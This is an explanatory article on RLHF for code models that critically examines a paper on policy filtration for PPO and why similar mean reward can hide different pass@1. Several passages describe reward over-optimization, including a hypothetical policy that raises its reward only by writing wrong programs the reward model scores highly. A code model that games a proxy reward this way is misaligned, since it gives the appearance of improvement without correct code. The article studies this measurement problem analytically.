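# Pass@1 and reward as measures of code-generation RLHF: how similar reward can hide different correctness

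## What reward and pass@1 measure

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on judgments about which of its responses are better. People can't judge every response a model writes during training, so developers train a second model, the reward model, on recorded judgments. They then train the language model to write responses that the reward model scores highly. The method is best known from chat assistants, but developers also use it on models that write code. For those models, the judgments often aren't human and may come from running tests or from another model.

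Researchers can run a program to see whether it works, which they can't do with most chat responses. When they train a code model, they can therefore track pass@1 as well as mean reward. Mean reward is the reward model's score averaged over the model's responses to a set of prompts. Pass@1 is the share of programming problems that a single generated program solves, where solving a problem means passing all of its tests. The two don't always rise and fall together. *Policy Filtration for RLHF to Mitigate Noise in Reward Models* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) reports two training methods with similar reward, one of which produced a model that solved noticeably more problems.

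### From example solutions to a reward model

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT models, describes the usual RLHF method, which Zhang and colleagues follow for code.

RLHF begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Developers take a pretrained language model, which predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) of a text, and train it further on prompts paired with good responses. For code, the prompts are programming tasks and the responses are solutions. The result is a usable code model and the starting point for the later stages of training. Researchers call the model being trained the policy and treat it as a probability distribution over responses, where π(y|x) is the probability that it writes response y given prompt x.

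The next step is to collect comparisons. The SFT model writes several responses to each prompt, and a person or an automated method decides which of two is better. For InstructGPT, human labelers ranked between four and nine responses at a time, and a ranking of nine yields 36 pairs. Zhang and colleagues had their SFT model write five programs per prompt and kept the two whose text differed most.

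The reward model is usually a copy of the SFT model with a new final layer that outputs a single number r(x, y). To connect that number with the recorded preferences, developers use a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952 for paired comparisons:

P(y₁ beats y₂ | x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If two programs have equal rewards, the formula gives each a 50% chance of being preferred. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scored program a 73% chance, and a gap of 2 gives it 88%. Training minimizes −log P over the pairs, which makes the recorded preferences as probable as possible. With a gap of 1, the loss on a pair is 0.31 if the higher-scored program was the preferred one and 1.31 if it was not. The loss is largest when the reward model scores the wrong program higher by a wide gap. *From Approximation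 to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes the procedure as logistic regression on reward differences.

Reward models are far from perfect even at predicting the preferences they are trained on. The InstructGPT reward models predicted the choices of the labelers they learned from about 72% of the time, and the labelers agreed with one another about 73% of the time. These figures are for general text, not code, but they give an idea of how noisy preference data can be.

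### Why a reward has no natural zero

Only the difference between two rewards enters the formula. Add 10 to both and every predicted preference stays as it was. The added amount may even vary from prompt to prompt: replace r(x, y) by r(x, y) + f(x), for any function f of the prompt alone, and

[r(x, y₁) + f(x)] − [r(x, y₂) + f(x)] = r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂).

*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which introduced a way of training on preferences without a separate reward model, relies on exactly this cancellation.

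The reward model is trained on comparisons between two responses to the same prompt. Labelers never compare a sorting routine with a prime-number test, so training doesn't determine how the scores of the two should relate. The model may still give roughly comparable scores across prompts, but the loss doesn't require it.

Developers therefore set a reward model's zero point by convention. The InstructGPT team shifted its reward model so that the labelers' demonstrations averaged 0. In Anthropic's paper *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) had to add an offset to each of several reward models to compare them on one chart.

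Reward has a unit, but it measures preference rather than correctness. Under the formula, a difference in reward is the logarithm of the odds that one response beats the other. Doubling every reward therefore changes the predictions (a gap of 1 becomes a gap of 2, and 73% becomes 88%), so *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) is a little too strong in calling the reward "scale-free". In practice, the unit is often lost. Zhang and colleagues describe a reward model with outputs between −1 and 1. Taken literally, the formula would then never give one response more than an 88% chance of beating another. They also normalize the rewards before training on them. A mean reward of 0.6 on such a scale does not mean that 60% of the programs work, and it cannot be interpreted without looking at the reward model.

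Mean rewards can still be compared between two policies run on the same prompts and scored by the same reward model. The arbitrary per-prompt term f(x) appears in both means and cancels, so it doesn't affect the gap between them. That gap measures how much higher the reward model scores one policy's outputs than the other's.

### PPO and the KL penalty

Developers then train the policy against the reward model, most often with proximal policy optimization (PPO). In each round, the policy generates responses to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an update shifts probability towards responses that did better than expected. PPO clips each update to limit how far a single batch can move the policy.

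The policy does not maximize reward alone. The objective is the average, over prompts and responses, of

r(x, y) − β · log[π(y|x) / π_SFT(y|x)].

The average of the logarithm over the policy's own responses is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the policy and the SFT model. It measures how far the policy has moved from its starting point, and is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. If the SFT model writes program A or program B with probability one half each, and the trained policy writes A 90% of the time, the KL divergence is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37. The probability of a whole program is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so the logarithm splits into a sum over tokens. This lets the software apply the penalty token by token, while the reward is given only at the end.

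The penalty is meant to limit over-optimization, or raising a proxy reward past the point where the quality it stands for stops improving or falls. A reward model was trained on responses that resemble the SFT model's, and its scores become less reliable as the policy moves further from them. The penalty's strength depends on β. Bai and colleagues set β to 0.001 and the KL divergence typically stayed below 100, so the penalty was typically less than 0.1 in reward. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a reward difference of 0.1 changes a 50% preference to 52.5%. They remark that the penalty "might actually be wholly unnecessary".

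PPO does not need the reward to have a fixed zero or unit. Adding f(x) to the reward adds the same constant for every response to a prompt, so the best policy stays the same, as *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) proves. Doubling all rewards changes the best policy in the same way as halving β.

### HumanEval and the tests that decide it

*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced Codex, OpenAI's early code model, and HumanEval, a set of 164 Python problems. The researchers wrote the problems by hand because Codex had trained on a large share of the public code on GitHub, which already included solutions to many existing exercises.

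Each problem consists of the first line of a function, with its name and arguments, and a docstring that briefly describes what the function should do, usually with a few examples. The model writes the rest of the function. A program then runs the function on the problem's tests, an average of 7.7 per problem, inside a sandbox that keeps untrusted code away from the host machine and the network. The function counts as correct only if it passes every test.

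One of the problems is to write a function that returns whether a number is prime, and the docstring specifies that 1 is not. Chen and colleagues print eight attempts by their largest Codex model. Three pass, and one of the five failures is an empty stub. The other four loop through possible divisors and return False if they find one and True if they don't, which is right for every whole number from 2 up but wrong for 1. One of the passing programs uses the same loop but checks for 1 first.

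The benchmark runs programs instead of comparing their text with a reference solution because nearly identical programs can behave differently, and programs that look nothing alike can both be correct. When Chen and colleagues computed BLEU, a score for textual similarity to a reference, the values for correct and incorrect programs overlapped heavily. However, a program can pass seven or eight tests and still be wrong on an input that none of them covers.

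### The pass@k estimator

The same model can solve a problem on one attempt and fail it on the next, so the measure has to allow for chance. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts passes. The obvious way to estimate it is to draw k programs per problem and look, but the result jumps around from run to run. Chen and colleagues instead draw a larger number n of programs, count the c that pass, and compute

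pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k)/C(n, k),

averaged over all problems. Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k programs out of n, and C(n−c, k) is the number of ways to choose k that all fail. The fraction is therefore the chance that a random handful of k contains no working program. Since a random handful from n independent attempts is itself a set of k independent attempts, the estimate is right on average for any n of at least k.

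For k = 1 the formula becomes very simple. There are n ways to choose one program and n−c ways to choose one that fails, so

pass@1 = 1 − (n−c)/n = c/n,

the plain share of attempts that pass.

In the prime-number problem, n = 8 and c = 3, so pass@1 is 3/8, or 37.5%. For k = 2 there are 28 possible pairs, of which 10 contain only failures, so pass@2 is 1 − 10/28, about 64%. The shortcut 1 − (1 − 3/8)² gives 61%, and Chen and colleagues show that it underestimates pass@2 on average.

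Pass@1 is an average over problems, so it can hide large differences between them. For three example problems from Chen and colleagues, a single attempt passes with probability 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005, and a benchmark of just those three would have an expected pass@1 of about 36%. On the full set, the largest Codex model solved 28.8% of problems with one attempt each and 70.2% with 100 attempts each.

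### Greedy decoding and sampling

All of this assumes that attempts vary, which depends on how the model's tokens are chosen. At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Sampling draws one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature adjusts them, and the lower it is, the more often sampling picks the most likely tokens. Greedy decoding always picks the most likely token, so the model writes the same program every time it gets the same prompt.

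Under greedy decoding, n is 1, c is 0 or 1, and pass@1 is the number of solved problems divided by 164, so it can change only in steps of about 0.6 percentage points. It also differs from pass@1 under sampling. If a policy writes a correct program for a problem in 40% of its samples, sampled pass@1 on that problem is about 0.4, while greedy pass@1 is either 1 or 0, depending on whether choosing the most likely token at each step produces a correct program.

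Published pass@1 figures mix greedy decoding and sampling, and the sampling settings also differ. Chen and colleagues drew 200 programs per problem and found, for one mid-sized model, that a temperature of 0.2 was best for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100. *PythonSaga* (2024) notes that the number of samples per problem, n, varies a great deal between papers, and that the makers of the code model StarCoder used 200 for open models and 20 for models available only through a paid interface. Zhang and colleagues use greedy decoding. PPO learns from samples, so the reward logged during training is an average over sampled responses, while greedy pass@1 depends only on the greedy response to each problem.

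### The two measures side by side

| | Mean reward | Pass@1 |
|---|---|---|
| What it needs | Prompts and a trained reward model | Problems with tests, and a safe place to run code |
| Main expense | Collecting comparisons, then a pass through a large model for each response | Writing the tests |
| Where one can compute it | Any prompt | Executable code for problems that have tests |
| Result for one response | A number on an arbitrary scale | Pass or fail |
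| What a high value means | The reward model scores the responses highly | The programs pass the tests |

Running the tests takes little compute. A greedy evaluation on HumanEval runs 164 short programs, and 200 samples per problem brings the total to 32,800. The bigger constraint is that someone must first write good tests. *A Survey on Large Language Models for Code Generation* (2024) notes that test-based measures depend heavily on the quality of the tests and cannot assess code that can't be executed.

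Reward has no such limit, which is one reason researchers watch it during training. Tracking it then requires no extra scoring, because PPO already scores every response. PPO is also designed to raise reward, so a flat curve is an early sign that something in the training has gone wrong. Because the score is continuous, it can change even when every pass or fail result stays the same. Bai and colleagues tracked reward on held-out prompts during training, and they describe the alternative for conversation, new comparisons by crowdworkers, as slow and expensive.

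Researchers sometimes use reward as a stand-in for quality. The InstructGPT team, for example, chose its final SFT model by reward-model score on a validation set. There may be few other measures for open-ended conversation, but for code, researchers can check reward against tests, and they began doing so early. In 2022, Bai and colleagues evaluated their RLHF models on HumanEval, although their preference data contained little code. They found modest gains for the larger models and losses for the smaller ones.

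## An experiment with similar reward and different pass@1

Every learned reward model scores some bad responses highly and some good ones poorly. Much research tries to make the reward model more accurate, but Zhang and colleagues left it unchanged and looked for the scores that are safest to train on. Their method, policy filtration for PPO (PF-PPO), excludes some of the policy's responses before each update. They first released the work in 2024 and published it at ICML in 2025.

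### Middling rewards are the least reliable

To see which reward scores they could trust, Zhang and colleagues had a fine-tuned code model write 10 responses to each of HumanEval's 164 prompts. They scored each of the 1,640 programs with the reward model and checked whether it was correct. They then grouped programs with similar rewards and calculated the share of correct programs in each group. They did all of this ten times and plotted correctness against reward, with one line for each run.

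Where rewards were high (above 0.8, for example) or low, the share of correct programs among those with similar rewards was about the same in every repetition. In the middle range, it varied more. The same pattern appeared on MBPP (another set of short Python problems), problems from the programming website LeetCode, and two sets of maths problems. The paper's explanation is that some programs are easy to judge because they match a familiar solution or contain an obvious mistake. A program that tries an unusual approach is hard for a person to judge, so it is probably hard for a reward model too.

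"Reliable" has a narrow meaning here, and chance alone would produce some of the pattern. Suppose each group contains 50 programs. If half of the programs at some reward level are correct, the share of correct programs in a group will typically vary by about 7 percentage points between repetitions. If 95% are correct, it will vary by about 3. So even if every reward corresponded exactly to a fixed chance of being correct, the lines would spread out wherever that chance was near one half. A middling reward is weak evidence about whether a program works, but the reward model isn't necessarily making more mistakes there than it should.

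### How PF-PPO chooses what to train on

For each prompt, PF-PPO goes through four steps:

1. The policy writes N responses. In the experiments, N is 5.
2. The reward model scores all five, and the software ranks them from highest to lowest.
3. The software selects responses at random, with a fixed probability for each rank.
4. PPO updates the policy on the selected responses in the usual way.

The probabilities in step 3 define the variants of the method. Zhang and colleagues tried best-of-N, best-random and best-worst:

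| Rank by reward | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 1/5 | 1/5 | 1/5 | 1/5 | 1/5 |
| Best-of-N | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Best-random | 1/2 | 1/8 | 1/8 | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| Best-worst | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |

Best-random and best-worst filtering each keep two of the five responses on average. The three middle ranks supply 60% of the training data without a filter, 37.5% under best-random, and none under best-worst.

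The filter uses a response's rank among the five answers to one prompt, while the reliability curves use the reward itself. Filtering by rank therefore only roughly avoids the range where rewards are unreliable. If all five programs for a hard problem score between 0.1 and 0.3, best-worst still trains on two programs with middling rewards. If all five score above 0.8, even the lowest-ranked one has a reward in the reliable range.

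PPO assumes that the responses it learns from come straight from the current policy, but PF-PPO's selection step changes how often each kind of response appears. PF-PPO makes a second approximation by not correcting for this difference. It leaves the rest of PPO unchanged, which makes it easy to add to existing software.

### The models and the baselines

All the HumanEval runs started from a DeepSeek model with 6.7 billion parameters. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned it on 130,000 examples from two public collections of programming tasks. They took 7,000 prompts from the same collections to train the reward model and 3,000 for PPO. Each PPO run went through its prompts five times.

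The experiment compared PF-PPO with two versions of ordinary PPO. PPO-S generates one response per prompt, while PPO-M generates five and trains on all of them. PPO-S uses five times as many prompts in each iteration, so both train on the same number of responses. Comparing PPO-S with PPO-M shows the effect of generating several responses per prompt, and comparing PPO-M with PF-PPO shows the effect of filtering.

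The runs also shared one SFT model and one reward model. Sharing the reward model makes it meaningful to call their rewards similar, since each reward model has its own zero point and scale.

PF-PPO does less training than PPO-M. Both generate and score the same number of responses, but PF-PPO updates the policy on only two fifths of them.

For a harder benchmark, the team built LeetCode Contest from 160 problems in LeetCode's weekly contests between July 2022 and January 2024. Each problem has 100 tests, compared with an average of fewer than eight in HumanEval. The team trained separate models for this benchmark, using 1,000 LeetCode problems for fine-tuning and PPO and 400 prompts for the reward model.

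### Similar reward, higher pass@1

Zhang and colleagues plot two rewards on HumanEval. Training reward is the average over the responses that the filter selected, and evaluation reward is the average over unfiltered responses from the policy. Only evaluation reward allows a fair comparison, because filtering alone changes the average. For example, if five responses from the same policy have rewards of 0.9, 0.4, 0.3, 0.1 and −0.6, their plain average is 0.22, but the expected reward of a selected response is 0.475 under best-random and 0.15 under best-worst.

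On both curves, PPO-M and PF-PPO finished above PPO-S. PF-PPO's reward was at least as high as PPO-M's, and the paper calls the two "similar". Its pass@1, however, was clearly higher. These are the best pass@1 scores of each method, in percent:

| Method | HumanEval | MBPP | LeetCode Contest |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 74.2 | 70.8 | 15.2 |
| PPO-S | 78.1 | 73.8 | 25.2 |
| PPO-M | 80.2 | 75.0 | 29.8 |
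| PF-PPO, best-of-N | 75.8 | 71.7 | 16.8 |
| PF-PPO, best-random | 82.9 | 75.9 | 33.0 |
| PF-PPO, best-worst | 82.4 | 76.2 | 30.4 |

On HumanEval, best-random beat PPO-M by 2.7 points, which is between four and five of the 164 problems, few enough that chance could matter. On MBPP, the two successful variants gained 0.9 and 1.2 points. On LeetCode Contest, best-random gained 3.2 points, but best-worst gained 0.6, which is about one problem.

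A good part of PF-PPO's lead over PPO-S comes from generating several responses per prompt, which PPO-M also does. On HumanEval, this accounts for 2.1 points of best-random's 4.8-point lead. On LeetCode Contest, it accounts for 4.6 points of best-random's 7.8-point lead and nearly all of best-worst's lead.

BOND, which uses supervised learning to imitate the best of N responses, was a slightly stronger competitor than PPO-M. It scored 80.8 on HumanEval, 75.2 on MBPP and 30.0 on LeetCode Contest. Direct preference optimization (DPO) and three related methods scored between 77.9 and 78.4 on HumanEval, about the same as PPO-S.

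The gains in the paper's abstract look larger, at 7.9% on HumanEval, 0.7% on MBPP and 10.0% on LeetCode Contest. They match relative gains over Magicoder on HumanEval and MBPP and over BOND on LeetCode, not the gaps between PF-PPO and PPO-M. On HumanEval, for example, PF-PPO's 82.9 is 7.9% more than the 76.8 of Magicoder, which the paper lists as the best earlier model of this size.

Each score is also the highest of five, because the team evaluated every method after each pass through the prompts and kept its best result on each benchmark. The table therefore compares peak pass@1, while the claim about reward describes the whole curves. A policy at its peak pass@1 needn't have the same reward as it does at the end of training. The reward curves are for HumanEval, so the finding of similar reward with different correctness applies to that benchmark. On the other two, higher pass@1 might have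 come with higher reward.

Some of the published numbers are inconsistent. PPO-M scores 80.2 on HumanEval in the main comparison but 80.8 in a later comparison of filters, which would reduce best-random's lead to 2.1 points. Neither number can come from a single greedy run, because 131 solved problems out of 164 is 79.9% and 132 is 80.5%. The same is true of the 33.0% on LeetCode Contest, which would be 52.8 of 160 problems. Averaging over several runs would explain such values, but readers would then need to know the spread across runs to judge a gap of two or three points.

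### Does reliability explain the gap?

According to Zhang and colleagues, PF-PPO does better because it trains on the range where the reward model is reliable, which reduces over-optimization. The experiment shows that a policy trained on filtered responses reached a higher pass@1 than one trained on all of them, with the same starting model and reward model. Separately, the reliability curves show that correctness is less consistent at middling rewards. Together, these results suggest that the filter works because it removes unreliable rewards, but they don't test this directly.

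The paper cites its LeetCode Contest results as support for this explanation. The reward model is less accurate on that benchmark, especially when both programs in a pair contain errors, and the paper argues that this makes middling rewards even less reliable. If so, filtering should help more there, and best-random does have its largest lead over PPO-M on this benchmark. But best-worst should benefit most, because it never trains on the middle ranks, and yet it barely beats PPO-M.

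The Best-of-N result also fits the explanation poorly. Best-of-N trains only on the top-ranked response, whose reward should be the most reliable, yet it scored worst of all the PPO methods. The paper's view is that reinforcement learning also needs bad examples for contrast. This seems right because PPO compares each response's reward with a predicted reward. If it trains only on top-ranked responses, the prediction moves toward their typical reward, and PPO makes the ones that score below it less likely.

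If contrast matters, though, it could account for much of the gain from best-worst filtering even if the reward model is no less reliable in the middle. For example, a reward model might sort programs into five levels, with 30%, 40%, 50%, 60% and 70% of programs correct from lowest to highest. In a pair with one program from the top level and one from the bottom, only the higher-scored program works 49% of the time, and only the lower-scored one works 9% of the time. For a pair from the 60% and 50% levels, the figures are 30% and 20%. Training that favours the higher-scored program is therefore much more likely to favour the right one when the two levels are far apart. Best-worst filtering would improve the training data even though this reward model is no less accurate in the middle.

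PF-PPO also trains on 60% fewer responses than PPO-M. This may move the policy less, which could affect pass@1 by itself. A run that kept two of the five responses at random would separate the effect of training on less data from the effect of choosing by reward. Zhang and colleagues compare eleven strategies on HumanEval and MBPP, but random selection of this kind isn't among them.

Over-optimization is even harder to infer from the result, because it is a pattern over training. The final gap would look the same if PPO-M's pass@1 had risen throughout and PF-PPO's had risen faster.

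The evidence that filtering by reward helps is stronger than the evidence for any one explanation of why. Besides best-random and best-worst, the paper tests five other filters that keep or favour high-scored responses without dropping all the others. All seven beat PPO-M on HumanEval, even with PPO-M at 80.8, and six of the seven beat it on MBPP. They share a starting model and a reward model, so their results aren't independent, but the similar results make a lucky run of one variant a less likely explanation.

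### Four programs for one problem

Zhang and colleagues print four responses to one task to illustrate the reward model's errors. The task is to write a function that turns a fraction into a decimal string, with any repeating digits in parentheses. For example, 1/3 should become "0.(3)" and 1/6 should become "0.1(6)".

Two of the programs are correct, and both use the same method. They do long division, record each remainder, and stop when a remainder repeats. The one that received a high reward has descriptive variable names, a comment on almost every step and a long explanation before the code. The other received a low reward, which the paper attributes to poor readability because the program packs several operations into one line.

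An incorrect program also received a high reward. It stores the decimal point in the same list as the digits but doesn't count it when inserting the opening parenthesis, so the parenthesis ends up one place too far to the left. For 1/3 the program returns "0(.3)". For 1/6 it returns "0.(16)", which looks like a proper answer but means 0.161616… instead of 0.1666…. It handles terminating fractions such as 1/2 correctly. The paper describes the program as a mixture of two correct approaches and notes that even GPT-4 has trouble finding the mistake, though running the program on 1/3 would expose it.

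The remaining program is incorrect and received a low reward. It handles repeating decimals properly but assumes that every decimal repeats. When it reaches a remainder of zero, as it does with 1/2, it looks up a position that it never stored and crashes.

Both faulty programs work for some fractions and fail for others, but their rewards were far apart. The low-scored correct program and the high-scored incorrect one suggest that the reward depends on presentation as well as correctness. Four hand-picked responses can't show how often this happens. The reward model also scores the explanation around the code, so the code's layout may not be the reason for the low score.

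The example is also a problem for PF-PPO, because both mistakes are at the ends of the reward range, which the method treats as reliable. If the incorrect program ranked first among five responses and the correct one ranked last, best-worst filtering would select only those two, and training would make the incorrect program more likely and the correct one less likely. Ordinary PPO would also train on the other three responses, which would dilute the error. The reliability curves suggest that such errors are less common at the ends than in the middle, but filtering gives them more weight when they occur.

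The paper also compares the trained policies' coding styles. For a problem about finding safe nodes in a directed graph, both PF-PPO and PPO-S produced correct programs, but PF-PPO's was a simpler recursive search. Zhang and colleagues found PF-PPO's answers generally shorter and more conventional. This difference in style doesn't explain why more of PF-PPO's programs pass.

### Predicting which filter will work

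A full PPO run is expensive, so Zhang and colleagues wanted a way to choose a filter beforehand. They use the coefficient of determination, R², which measures how well a straight line through the rewards predicts correctness:

R² = 1 − Σ(sᵢ − ŝᵢ)² / Σ(sᵢ − s̄)².

Here sᵢ is an actual score, ŝᵢ is the line's prediction and s̄ is the average score. R² is 1 if the line predicts every score exactly and 0 if it does no better than always predicting the average. To calculate it, the team applied each filter to responses from an existing policy, grouped the selected responses by reward and fitted the line to the group averages. For responses from the SFT model, R² was 0.886 without a filter, 0.454 for best-of-N, 0.922 for best-random and 0.952 for best-worst. The order was the same for policies from the middle and end of an ordinary RLHF run.

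These values look very high for a reward model that makes mistakes like the ones above, largely because they are computed on group averages. If the five levels of the imaginary reward model are evenly spaced and equally common, the group averages lie exactly on a line, so their R² is 1. For individual programs, which either work or don't, R² is only 0.08. A reward can therefore have an R² of 0.95 on group averages and still poorly predict whether a single program works, which matters because PPO trains on single programs.

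R² also depends on how spread out the rewards are. If we keep only the top and bottom levels of the example, R² for individual programs doubles to 0.16, although no program's score has become more accurate. Best-worst widens the spread in this way. Best-of-N narrows it, which probably helps explain why its R² is so low even though it selects from the top, where rewards are supposedly reliable.

To test whether R² predicts pass@1, the paper compares PPO-S, PPO-M and the three PF-PPO variants with six other filters. Three use fixed reward thresholds. PPO-top keeps responses above a threshold, PPO-top-random also keeps a random half of the others, and PPO-top-bottom keeps responses above the threshold and those below a second, lower one. The other three, PPO-pow-1 to PPO-pow-3, weight each response by the absolute value of its reward raised to the power 1, 2 or 3. A response with a reward of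 0.9 gets 3 times the weight of one with 0.3 under PPO-pow-1, and 27 times the weight under PPO-pow-3.

| Strategy | R² (SFT model) | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| PF-PPO, best-worst | 0.952 | 82.4 | 76.2 |
| PPO-pow-3 | 0.946 | 81.9 | 76.5 |
| PPO-pow-2 | 0.939 | 81.3 | 75.4 |
| PPO-top-bottom | 0.927 | 81.7 | 75.4 |
| PPO-pow-1 | 0.926 | 81.0 | 74.2 |
| PPO-top-random | 0.889 | 81.9 | 75.3 |
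| PPO-M | 0.886 | 80.8 | 75.0 |
| PF-PPO, best-random | 0.841 | 82.9 | 75.9 |
| PPO-S | 0.782 | 78.1 | 73.8 |
| PPO-top | 0.621 | 80.5 | 71.2 |
| PF-PPO, best-of-N | 0.454 | 75.8 | 71.7 |

Zhang and colleagues say that R² and performance are positively correlated in general, and across the eleven strategies the correlation is 0.80 on HumanEval and 0.88 on MBPP. Much of the HumanEval correlation comes from best-of-N, which is far below the other strategies on both R² and performance. Without best-of-N, the correlation falls to 0.47 on HumanEval but stays at 0.88 on MBPP. R² seems useful for ruling out filters that keep only top responses, but it is much less useful for choosing among the other strategies.

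R² fails most clearly for best-random, which has the highest HumanEval score but ranks eighth of eleven on R², below PPO-M. A developer who relied on these values would have preferred no filtering to the filter that worked best. Best-random's R² of 0.841 also conflicts with the 0.922 that the paper gives elsewhere for the same filter and SFT model. With 0.922, best-random would rank sixth, ahead of PPO-M but still behind five strategies that it beat on HumanEval.

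PPO-S and PPO-M also differ in R² (0.782 and 0.886), even though both use unfiltered responses. Group size may explain this, since averages over fewer responses are noisier. If so, differences of a few hundredths between filters mean very little.

The paper also concludes that filters based on rank do better than those based on thresholds or weights. That is true on HumanEval, but PPO-pow-3 scores best on MBPP. The paper calls R² an imperfect heuristic and says the best filter will probably vary with the task, the reward model and the base model. Calculating R² also requires knowing which responses are correct, which for code means having tests for at least a sample of problems.

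### Beyond the original experiments

Zhang and colleagues describe their work as mostly empirical, leave theory for later, and say the method works across maths, code, knowledge and instruction-following tasks. But the HumanEval comparison with PPO-M used a single base model, so it can't show whether larger or more general models would gain as much from filtering.

*GEOALIGN* (2026), a paper on choosing responses for reinforcement learning, includes the best-random and best-worst versions of PF-PPO among its baselines. Using PF-PPO as a baseline does not repeat the original comparison, which would require training PPO-M and PF-PPO against the same reward model, confirming that their rewards are similar, and then measuring pass@1 over several runs.

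## How equal average reward can hide unequal correctness

PF-PPO can have higher pass@1 at similar reward because mean reward need not determine correctness. In *The Alignment Ceiling*, Lambert and Calandra write that people commonly assume a model is improving as long as its reward rises, but they call the assumed link between reward-model scores and later evaluations unproven. For code, where every program either passes or fails its tests, simple algebra shows how two models can have the same average reward but different pass rates.

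### Splitting mean reward into correct and incorrect programs

Let p be the probability that a policy's response is correct, m₁ the mean reward of its correct responses, and m₀ the mean reward of its incorrect ones. Then

mean reward = p·m₁ + (1 − p)·m₀.

Very different values on the right can give the same mean:

| | p | m₁ | m₀ | Mean reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.62 |
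| Policy B | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.41 | 0.62 |

Policy A solves 10 percentage points more of the problems. Policy B earns the same average reward mostly because its wrong programs score 0.11 higher than A's. This can happen even though the same reward model scores both policies, because m₀ depends on which wrong programs a policy writes. Policy B's wrong programs might have clear variable names and helpful comments, like the faulty fraction program that received a high reward.

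Suppose both policies started from an SFT model with p = 0.70, m₁ = 0.70 and m₀ = 0.30, which gives a mean reward of 0.58, and training raised the mean reward of both by 0.04. Their reward curves could be identical even if policy A improved by solving more problems, while policy B solved no more than before and only wrote programs that the reward model scored higher.

Zhang and colleagues found a smaller gap on HumanEval, where best-random filtering beat PPO-M by 2.7 points. If correct programs scored 0.4 more than incorrect ones under both methods, that improvement would add only 0.027 × 0.4, or about 0.011, to mean reward. Two curves that close would look the same on a chart of rewards between −1 and 1. Similar reward could therefore hide a few points of pass@1 even if m₁ and m₀ never changed, but something else has to compensate to hide a 10-point gap.

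### Prompts with different reward gaps

Because m₁ and m₀ are averages over all prompts, they can hide differences between prompts. For example, suppose a benchmark has two problems. On the easy one, correct programs score 0.9 and incorrect ones 0.1, a gap of 0.8. On the hard one, where mistakes are subtle, correct programs score 0.6 and incorrect ones 0.4, a gap of 0.2.

| | Easy problem solved | Hard problem solved | Pass@1 | Mean reward |
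|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy C | 90% | 50% | 70% | 0.66 |
| Policy D | 85% | 70% | 77.5% | 0.66 |

Compared with policy C, policy D gets 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.04 less reward on the easy problem and 0.20 × 0.2 = 0.04 more on the hard one. Mean reward is therefore the same for both policies, but pass@1 is 7.5 points higher for D.

In this example, the reward model scores every correct program above every incorrect program for the same problem, so even perfect accuracy on pairs doesn't prevent the discrepancy. The same gain in correctness raises reward four times as much on the easy problem, so PPO's objective favors improvement there.

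By contrast, differences in the overall level of reward between prompts cancel if both policies answer the same prompts equally often, as the term f(x) described earlier does. Training on comparisons leaves these levels undetermined, but *Poolwise* (2026) shows that training on absolute ratings would pull them towards the average rating for each prompt.

The Bradley–Terry loss affects the reward gap between correct and incorrect programs, but nothing in it requires that gap to be equal across problems. A gap of 0.8 corresponds to a 69% chance that the correct program is preferred, and a gap of 0.2 to a 55% chance. If preferences are more predictable on some problems than others, a well-trained reward model should have different gaps on those problems. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) also lets both the mean and the spread of rewards vary by prompt,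 though this is a modelling assumption, not a measurement.

### Rewards with the same mean but a different spread

Mean reward also doesn't measure how widely a policy's rewards vary. That variation can affect how many problems the policy solves if the chance that a program is correct doesn't rise linearly with its reward. Suppose that 30% of programs with a reward of 0.2 are correct, 80% of those with 0.6, and 90% of those with 1.0. A policy whose programs all score 0.6 solves 80% of problems. If half of another policy's programs score 0.2 and half score 1.0, it has the same mean reward but solves only 60%.

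If correctness rose with reward in a straight line from 30% to 90%, a reward of 0.6 would correspond to 60% correct and the two policies would tie. Here the curve flattens near the top, so very high rewards don't make up for very low ones. If the curve became steeper near the top, the policy with more varied rewards would be correct more often.

In the PF-PPO study, a straight line fitted the SFT model's group averages fairly well, with an R² of 0.886 for unfiltered responses. Curvature is therefore unlikely to explain a large difference in pass@1, but slight curvature could explain a difference of two or three points. The fit also describes responses from before PPO training, and the curve may have changed as the policy changed.

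### Sampled rewards and greedy programs

Reward and correctness have so far referred to the same responses, but the PF-PPO study measured them on different ones. Zhang and colleagues calculated evaluation reward from responses sampled from the policy, at a temperature they don't state, but measured pass@1 with greedy decoding. They also don't make clear which prompts they used for evaluation reward. They label the chart "HumanEval", but it also shows training reward, which comes from the training prompts.

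Suppose two policies attempt the same ten problems and, for simplicity, that greedy decoding solves a problem exactly when more than half of the policy's samples for it are correct. The first policy is right in 60% of its samples on every problem. The second is right in 90% of its samples on six problems and 15% on the other four. Both are right in 60% of samples overall, so if correct programs always score 0.7 and incorrect ones 0.3, both have a mean reward of 0.54. But greedy pass@1 is 100% for the first policy and 60% for the second.

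Real differences would be smaller, but a few problems where about half the samples are correct are enough to change pass@1. If the share of correct samples on one such problem rose from 48% to 52%, greedy decoding would go from failing the problem to solving it. With a reward gap of 0.4 between correct and incorrect samples, that change would raise mean reward across 164 problems by only about 0.0001. Four or five such changes would account for PF-PPO's entire 2.7-point lead over PPO-M.

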